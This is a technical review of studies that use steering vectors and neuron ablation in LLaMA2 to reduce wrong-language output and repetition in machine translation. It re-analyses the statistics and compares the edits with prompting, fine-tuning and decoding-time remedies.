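For a fall from five to three, the ratio is 0.6 and k is about 4.2. The interval runs from 0.14 to 2.5, so the result is compatible with anything from an 86% fall to a 151% rise. The table applies the formula to the two main edits in LLaMA2-7B, using counts calculated from the published rates.

| Edit and direction | Outputs with the error | Change | 95% interval |
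|---|---|---|---|
| MTV-I-D, English to German | 252 → 35 | −86% | −90% to −80% |
| MTV-I-D, English to Chinese | 678 → 204 | −70% | −74% to −65% |
| MTV-I-D, Chinese to English | 96 → 44 | −54% | −68% to −35% |
| MTV-I-D, German to English | 12 → 8 | −33% | −73% to +63% |
| Repetition neurons, English to German | 47 → 34 | −28% | −53% to +12% |
| Repetition neurons, English to Chinese | 182 → 147 | −19% | −35% to 0% |
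| Repetition neurons, Chinese to English | 41 → 31 | −24% | −53% to +21% |
| Repetition neurons, German to English | 5 → 3 | −40% | −86% to +151% |

The vector clearly reduced language mismatch in three of the four directions. No single repetition result is convincing, but the combined total fell from 275 loops to 215, a change of −22% (interval −35% to −7%). That would be modest evidence of a real effect if the outputs were independent.

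The one-shot results are not independent, because the test ran each sentence with five or six different examples. If a difficult sentence looped with every example, the interval for the combined result would widen to roughly −49% to +21%. The true interval is probably narrower than that but wider than if the results were independent, since a different example will sometimes prevent a loop.

Comparing the same outputs before and after the edit could make the estimate more precise. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, who steered models to mention hints that may have influenced their answers, counted results in this way:

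change = (outputs converted − outputs regressed) / all outputs

Here an output is converted if steering produced the wanted behavior and regressed if steering removed it. The net change, converted minus regressed, has an uncertainty of about ±1.96 × √(converted + regressed). Wang and colleagues report only totals, such as a fall from 47 loops to 34 in English to German. The edit could have repaired 13 outputs and broken none, which gives 13 ± 7, or repaired 30 and broken 17, which gives 13 ± 13 and might be no effect.

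### Other prompts

The vectors also come from a selection sample whose prompts all share one layout. Wang and colleagues tested whether the edits work with five other layouts, but only for English to Chinese. In the table, the dots stand for the English sentence. The mismatch rates are for MTV-I-D with no example in the prompt. The loop counts are out of 12,444 outputs and are for the shared repetition neurons with one example in the prompt.

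| Prompt | Language mismatch | Looping outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "English: …", then "Chinese:" on a new line | 32.7% → 9.8% | 182 → 147 |
| "Given the following source text: …, a good Chinese translation is:" | 28.6% → 5.8% | 166 → 84 |
| "If the original version says … then the Chinese version should say:" | 56.0% → 15.6% | 167 → 73 |
| "English: … = Chinese:" | 39.0% → 18.1% | 172 → 76 |
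| "… translates into Chinese as:" | 69.6% → 27.4% | 158 → 62 |
| "What is the Chinese translation of the sentence: …?" | 99.0% → 90.6% | 200 → 106 |

On four of the new prompts, the vector reduced mismatch by 53% to 80%, about as much as on the original. On the prompt phrased as a question, it reduced mismatch by only 9%. A high starting rate cannot be the whole reason, because the prompt with "translates into" began at 70% mismatch and still had a 61% reduction. The wording may matter more, since the other prompts all end with a colon, where the Chinese text should begin. After a question mark, a model without chat training might continue with an English sentence about the translation, or with another question. Steering the model more strongly towards translating would not necessarily change that.

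Switching off the neurons linked to repetition removed 47% to 61% of loops on the new prompts, but only 19% on the prompt layout that the researchers had used to find those neurons. This is surprising, because an edit would normally work best on the layout used to develop it. The gap looks too large to be chance, and the paper does not explain it, so some other difference between the runs may be responsible.

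The vector still corrects the output language on most of these prompts. The paper gives no BLEU or COMET scores for them, and nobody has shown whether the vector's side effects get better or worse.

### A larger model

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on LLaMA2-13B, but the results table almost certainly has its two Chinese columns swapped. It lists an unedited mismatch rate of 15.14% for Chinese to English. That test had 1,976 sentences, so 299 errors would give 15.13% and 300 would give 15.18%. The English-to-Chinese test had 2,074 sentences, and 314 errors would give 15.14%. In the column labelled English to Chinese, the rate after MTV-I-D works out to 1.62%, which matches 32 errors out of 1,976 but no whole number out of 2,074. Swapping the columns also makes the pattern of errors and BLEU scores resemble that of the smaller model.

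The next table corrects the swap. Each cell gives the number of wrong-language outputs, then BLEU.

| Direction | Unedited | Plain vector (MTV) | Shared heads (MTV-I) | Divided among shared heads (MTV-I-D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 82 of 557, 23.6 | 88, 23.5 | 18, 25.3 | 15, 26.6 |
| English to Chinese | 314 of 2,074, 22.3 | 286, 19.5 | 153, 18.4 | 126, 22.7 |
| Chinese to English | 60 of 1,976, 19.5 | 70, 19.6 | 39, 18.5 | 32, 17.8 |
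| German to English | 4 of 549, 38.9 | 4, 38.5 | 4, 37.4 | 2, 38.4 |

The plain vector largely failed in the larger model. In the smaller model, it had removed at least 70% of mismatches in every translation direction. In the larger one, it removed 9% in one direction and none in another, and it added errors in the other two. MTV-I-D still reduced mismatches by 47% to 82%, although the 50% drop in German to English is a difference of two sentences.

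In LLaMA2-7B, the shared-head vector might have done less damage only because it was weaker. But in LLaMA2-13B, it corrected far more errors than the plain vector, which a weaker version of the plain vector should not do. Leaving out the heads that the directions do not share therefore seems to improve the vector itself. However, the paper does not say which layer or how many heads it used for the plain vector in LLaMA2-13B, and a poor choice could have made that vector fail.

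As before, BLEU fell most in Chinese to English, by 9%, while COMET hardly changed. In English to Chinese, MTV-I-D increased the number of outputs in Chinese by 188, but BLEU rose by only 0.3 points. Either the corrected translations were poor or the edit made others worse.

The repetition edits had inconsistent effects across translation directions. For the shared neurons, the published changes in the number of loops range from −100% to +56%, but most are based on small counts. Loops fell from 2 to 0 in German to English and from 29 to 25 in English to German, but rose from 11 to about 17 in Chinese to English. English to Chinese, the only direction with many loops, stayed at about 160, so the total across the four directions was about the same.

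Doubling the shared translation neurons worked better, reducing English-to-Chinese loops from 159 to about 103, although Wang and colleagues had chosen those neurons to support correct translations rather than to stop repetition. Changing almost any influential neuron may disturb some loops, so a reduction does not prove that the edited neurons cause repetition.

### How reliably steering works elsewhere

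LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B belong to one family, and broader studies suggest that success in one family is a poor predictor of success in another. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on single-word tasks, including translation between English and four European languages, in models from many families. With the default settings, the vectors reached 90% of the accuracy of a five-example prompt in only 20% of model-task pairs. Searching for better settings raised this to 52%, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the settings using the same words they scored on.

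Translation out of English was hard to steer in many of the models, and it worked better with 64 or 128 heads than with 32 or fewer. The prompts contained no instruction, so the vector had to supply the whole task. Twelve heads were enough in LLaMA2, but there Wang and colleagues named the target language in the prompt.

An average can also hide opposite effects on individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues steered two models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's opinions and character. They used half of each set to build the vector and choose the layer, and the other half to test. In several sets, the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the test questions.

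Tan and colleagues then changed the instructions. The vectors usually still worked, but they tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the old and new instructions. The correlation was weak (−0.26 in one model and −0.46 in the other), but it suggests that an edit for correcting translations may transfer worst to the prompts that need it most, as happened with the question that produced 99% mismatch.

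Some of this unreliability is visible in the training examples. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors with seven kinds of prompt. All seven worked on average and none was clearly best, but each often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. Steering worked better when the training examples agreed with one another. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures this agreement as the cosine similarity between the difference in hidden states that each example produces and the final vector. For example, differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), and each has a similarity of 0.71 with that average. If both differences were (1, 0), the similarity would be 1. Researchers can calculate this similarity before running any test.

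Hundia and colleagues use a related measure to choose the layer. They record where each training example falls along the line of the steering vector, and compare examples that show the behavior (+) with examples that do not (−):

d′ = |mean(+) − mean(−)| / √((variance(+) + variance(−)) / 2)

If the two groups average +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. Searching only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs instead of 110, and achieved a median of 97% of the full search's gain on multiple-choice questions and 90% to 100% in free text. Trying fewer settings also reduces the chance of picking one that did well by luck. For flattery in Llama-3.1-8B, however, the shorter search picked a setting that scored 82% on the test questions, compared with 86% for the unsteered model.

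Hundia and colleagues also tried to predict which individual outputs steering would change. Their predictions worked for some multiple-choice sets but not consistently for free text. Translation is free text, so the multiple-choice findings may not fully apply to it.

The choice of model can matter more than the origin of the vector. Nguyen and colleagues found that steering worked reliably in only one of three models, Gemma-3 12B, where vectors built from one dataset or type of hint worked about as well on others. On average, steering also made 2% to 3% more of the answers loop or become incoherent. This count could only rise, because the researchers had excluded questions where the unsteered answer had this problem, but the result fits other evidence that steering can cause loops.

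### Separating selection, tuning and testing

A sound protocol chooses settings without using the test data. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which uses steering vectors during training, clearly reports which settings were fixed in advance and which were tuned. The researchers set the layer by a fixed rule, just past the middle of every model. They chose the strength once, using one small model and part of its training data, and reused it everywhere else. For a new model, they recommend choosing the layer using 500 held-back training examples. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this procedure picked the layer that also performed best on the test data.

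For translation, the three WMT rounds could serve as follows:

1. **Selection (2021).** Find the heads or neurons and calculate their averages.
2. **Tuning (2022).** Choose the layer, strength and number of components by a rule written down beforehand. The rule might be the highest COMET score among settings that do not increase loops, measured with several prompts, both with and without an example.
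3. **Testing (2023).** Freeze the edit, run it once, and report how many outputs it repaired and how many it broke in each direction.
4. **Transfer.** Repeat the test with prompts that played no part in the earlier steps. For a new model, repeat the selection and tuning as well, because heads and neurons do not correspond from one model to another.

The intervals should come from resampling whole source sentences, so that six versions of one sentence are not counted as six independent results. Measuring rare errors also takes more text than WMT provides. At the German-to-English rate of 0.18%, collecting 50 loops would take about 28,000 outputs, ideally each from a different sentence.

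## How do the edits compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

An edit that works on held-out text may still not be worth using, because simpler remedies can be tried first. The easiest is to put a few translated sentences in the prompt, and another is to fine-tune the model on translations. Wang and colleagues compared their edits with both on the 2023 test sentences.

They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B in two ways, both on the 2022 sentences they had used to find heads and neurons. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them:

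W(new) = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, and B and A are two much smaller matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At the study's rank of 64, B is 4,096 × 64 and A is 64 × 4,096, so training adjusts about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many.

The table gives the language mismatch ratio and then BLEU, converted from the published percentages. For one example, the study reports only that mismatch was rare.

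| Method | English to German | English to Chinese | Chinese to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, no example | 45.2%, 12.6 | 32.7%, 16.3 | 4.9%, 17.1 | 2.2%, 35.3 |
| MTV-I-D, no example | 6.3%, 22.3 | 9.8%, 20.4 | 2.2%, 14.7 | 1.5%, 35.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, no example | 16.9%, 19.6 | 11.0%, 26.6 | 3.2%, 17.7 | 2.0%, 36.1 |
| LoRA, no example | 2.2%, 27.1 | 7.3%, 29.8 | 1.0%, 18.3 | 0.4%, 35.6 |
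| One example | 25.0 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 36.5 |
| Five examples | 3.6%, 25.4 | 5.7%, 28.9 | 2.4%, 19.3 | 0.5%, 37.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their edits are sometimes comparable with the traditional methods or better. Their results support this for full fine-tuning, which left more outputs in the wrong language than MTV-I-D in every translation direction and had a lower BLEU score from English to German. But full fine-tuning was a weak baseline. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 200 times lower than LoRA's, so the model may have changed very little. LoRA and prompting with five examples both had higher BLEU scores than MTV-I-D in all four directions. The researchers acknowledge that full fine-tuning and LoRA could both be improved.

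A single example also beats the vector, though the paper does not stress this. Its lead is 2.7 BLEU points in English to German, 7.4 in English to Chinese, 4.2 in Chinese to English and 1.4 in German to English. Its COMET scores are also higher, by 0.7 to 3.0 points. Outputs still in the wrong language explain only part of the gap. If BLEU were a plain average, the edited model's Chinese outputs alone would score about 22, still more than five points below the result with one example.

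The one-example scores are averages over five or six different examples per sentence, so the score with any single example could be somewhat higher or lower. Going from one example to five added only 0.4 to 1.1 points, so most of the benefit comes from the first example.

### Repetition

The neuron edit compares better with the alternatives on repetition. The next table shows the share of outputs that looped, then BLEU. All rows except the last use one example in the prompt.

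| Method | English to German | English to Chinese | Chinese to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.41%, 25.0 | 1.46%, 27.8 | 0.35%, 18.9 | 0.18%, 36.5 |
| Shared repetition neurons off | 1.02%, 25.1 | 1.18%, 27.7 | 0.26%, 19.0 | 0.11%, 36.8 |
| LoRA | 0.36%, 24.4 | 1.31%, 27.9 | 0.37%, 18.9 | 0.04%, 33.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.05%, 26.2 | 1.79%, 29.0 | 0.27%, 19.3 | 0.22%, 37.0 |
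| Five examples | 1.62%, 25.4 | 1.21%, 28.9 | 0.30%, 19.3 | 0.18%, 37.1 |

Across all four directions, the unedited model produced 275 loops. Turning the neurons off reduced this to 215 and LoRA reduced it to 220, while full fine-tuning raised it to 296. Prompting with five examples instead of one made little difference, giving 41 loops where 46 would be expected from the one-example rates. LoRA also lowered BLEU in German to English by 3.5 points. None of these methods prevents loops well, but the neuron edit is at least as good as the others and does little harm.

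### Running cost and access

In the Chinese-to-English timing test, MTV-I-D raised the average time per case by 37%, to 2.22 seconds. Switching off the repetition neurons raised it by 28%, to 1.70 seconds. Wang and colleagues call the overhead marginal. Adding a vector at twelve heads does take very little computation compared with the rest of the model, so the measured delay probably comes from unoptimized code and, for the vector, from longer outputs.

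Users can avoid some of this overhead by setting a neuron's output weights to zero, which switches it off permanently and lets the model run at its normal speed. LoRA has the same advantage because BA can be added to W before the model is used, but training took up to half a day on one data-center GPU.

The unedited model took 1.62 seconds per case in the vector test but 1.33 in the neuron test, probably because the neuron test used prompts with one example, as the study's other tests of that edit did. If so, the one-example prompt was faster than either edit. A model processes its prompt in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time, so a longer prompt that leads to a shorter answer can save time.

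Edits also need access to the model's internals. Someone who uses a model only through a company's interface can write a better prompt but can't add a vector at layer 11. Even with open weights, the software that runs the model has to allow changes to hidden states.

### Can an edit add to a good prompt?

Wang and colleagues describe their edits as compatible with prompting and fine-tuning, and suggest that combining them would bring further gains. However, they report no test of MTV-I-D with examples in the prompt or in a fine-tuned model. In the closest test, the original 32-head vector lowered BLEU and caused more loops when the prompt contained an example. Every result for the repetition neurons comes from prompts with an example, so that combination was tested, but the effect was small.

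Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, tested a combination directly, though not for translation. They gave three models six worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. They then added a difference-of-means vector for that language to the hidden states of part of the prompt, often the examples. They used separate data to build the vector, choose the settings and test the result. Average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B was as follows:

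| Task | English examples | English examples and vector | Examples in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 61.0% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| Arithmetic word problems (MSVAMP) | 65.8% | 68.6% | 70.1% |

The vector raised accuracy over English examples alone in all nine combinations of model and task, so an edit can help even when the prompt already contains examples. In seven of the nine, however, examples in the right language did better than the vector. Some of the gain may also be unrelated to language, because random vectors of the same length raised the mathematics score to 62.4%. The researchers measured accuracy, so the results don't show whether the vector would stop a model from answering in the wrong language.

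### Changing how the model picks tokens

Decoding remedies leave the hidden states alone and change the scores of possible next tokens just before the model picks one. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, introduced an early version for language models. It runs the model on two prompts, one asking for German and one asking for English, and scores each token y as

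score(y) = P(y | German prompt) − λ × P(y | English prompt)

Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.5 and "Die" 0.4 with the German prompt, while "The" has 0.9 and "Die" 0.01 with the English prompt. Subtracting half of each English-prompt probability (λ = 0.5) leaves "The" with a score of 0.05 and "Die" with 0.395, so the translation starts in German.

In Llama 2 Chat, wrong-language output generally fell as λ rose. Averaged over two model sizes, with and without an example, BLEU for English to German rose from 26.7 to 27.0 at λ = 0.5 but dropped to 25.0 at 0.9. As with the edits, too strong a setting harms translation, and the second prompt roughly doubles the computation. Sennrich and colleagues also found that one example did not stop this chat model from answering in English, so a single example, which worked in the base LLaMA2-7B, does not work for every model and prompt.

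The same idea works against repetition if the second prompt contains a random source sentence, because a loop tends to be probable whatever the source sentence is. In M2M-100, a small model built for translation, using both contrasts cut the share of repetitive outputs from 9.3% to 0.7%. This is a far larger reduction than any neuron edit achieved, but M2M-100 is a different kind of model, it had many more loops to remove, and the definition of repetition was looser. Average BLEU fell by 1.1 points in four directions between English and German or French, which had almost no loops to begin with.

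Newer methods avoid the second run by sorting the vocabulary by script. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, 2026) adds a constant α to the raw score of every token written in the target script. This multiplies the odds of each such token against any token outside that script by e^α. The odds between two target-script tokens stay the same, so the method favors the language without changing which of its words the model prefers.

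Llama3 8B Instruct wrote 92.5% of its news summaries in the wrong language when the prompt was in Russian but did not say which language to use. Naming the language in the prompt cut this to 2.9%, and boosting cut it to 0.1%. In Korean, the error rate was 99.6% when the prompt did not name the language, 27.3% when it did, and 10.4% with boosting. In most languages, ROUGE-L was slightly higher with boosting than with the explicit prompt. Boosting did not slow the model down, but a variant that acts only when the model's choice of language is uncertain cut speed by 27%.

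Favoring target-language tokens seems to work better than banning all others. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had Llama3-8B answer Chinese questions using English documents. An explicit instruction produced Chinese answers 68.4% of the time. Multiplying the scores of Chinese tokens by 1.1 and those of tokens in other languages by 0.9 raised this to 90.6%, and BLEU rose from 8.6 to 15.5. Allowing only target-language tokens gave a lower ROUGE score than the instruction alone and cut the average answer from 104 tokens to 39.

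In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a small network to select which scripts to allow at each step. The network takes the model's final hidden state as input, and it blocks tokens only when an unsuitable script is among the likely candidates. They tested it on translation from English into languages such as Arabic and Korean, using sentences whose references contain no Latin letters. Unlike the mismatch ratio, their error rate counts an output as an error if it contains even one stray letter.

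| Model | Outputs with Latin letters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.1% → 2.0% | 12.1 → 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% → 2.9% | 11.3 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.4% → 0.4% | 13.2 → 13.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% → 0.5% | 16.9 → 17.1 |

These quality results are better than those of most of the vectors. A prompt that warned Qwen3-8B about mixing languages cut the share of outputs with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. The gate sometimes blocks foreign words that belong in a translation. On sentences whose references may contain Latin letters, it cut the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs with such letters from 46.3% to 25.9%, while 38.4% of the references contained them.

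Sorting by script doesn't separate German from English, because both use the Latin alphabet. A method of this kind would not have corrected the 252 English-to-German outputs that LLaMA2-7B produced in the wrong language.

### When an edit is worth trying

An edit is most clearly useful when the prompt is fixed, such as when other software sends bare prompts that nobody can change. A vector can then supply some of what an example would. But anyone who can change a model's hidden states can usually also insert an example before the user's text, so this situation is less common than it may seem. When the prompt can be changed, a single extra instruction may be enough, as it nearly was for several models in the *TransClean* tests.

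Keeping prompts short is a weaker reason to choose an edit over an example in the prompt. An example lengthens every request, which matters when the sentences are short and the volume is large, or when the text already fills the available context. However, software can reduce the added computation by storing the model's processing of a fixed example and reusing it. Wang and colleagues also measured a loss in BLEU and extra running time with the edits.

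When data is scarce, edits have an advantage over fine-tuning. *LangFIR* builds a steering vector from about 100 sentences in the target language, with no translations. It runs these sentences and strings of random tokens through a sparse autoencoder, then discards the features that are active on both. In Llama 3.1 8B, this usually leaves fewer than five features per language. Averaged over three models and twelve target languages, the resulting vectors had the highest product of language accuracy and BLEU among the steering methods tested, including some that need parallel text. But the prompts did not name the target language, so the test doesn't show whether the vectors would help when the prompt names it. Scarce data is also not a reason to choose an edit over prompting, which needs only one translated sentence.

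Examples in the prompt don't always solve the problem. In tests by Li and colleagues, four examples in Russian nearly doubled ROUGE for Russian answers but lowered the share of answers in Russian from 99.1% to 89.5%. If examples fail and the competing languages share an alphabet, a script filter can't tell them apart, and the remaining options are fine-tuning, language-contrastive decoding or a steering vector. A vector is the easiest of these to try, provided someone checks how it affects translations that were already right.
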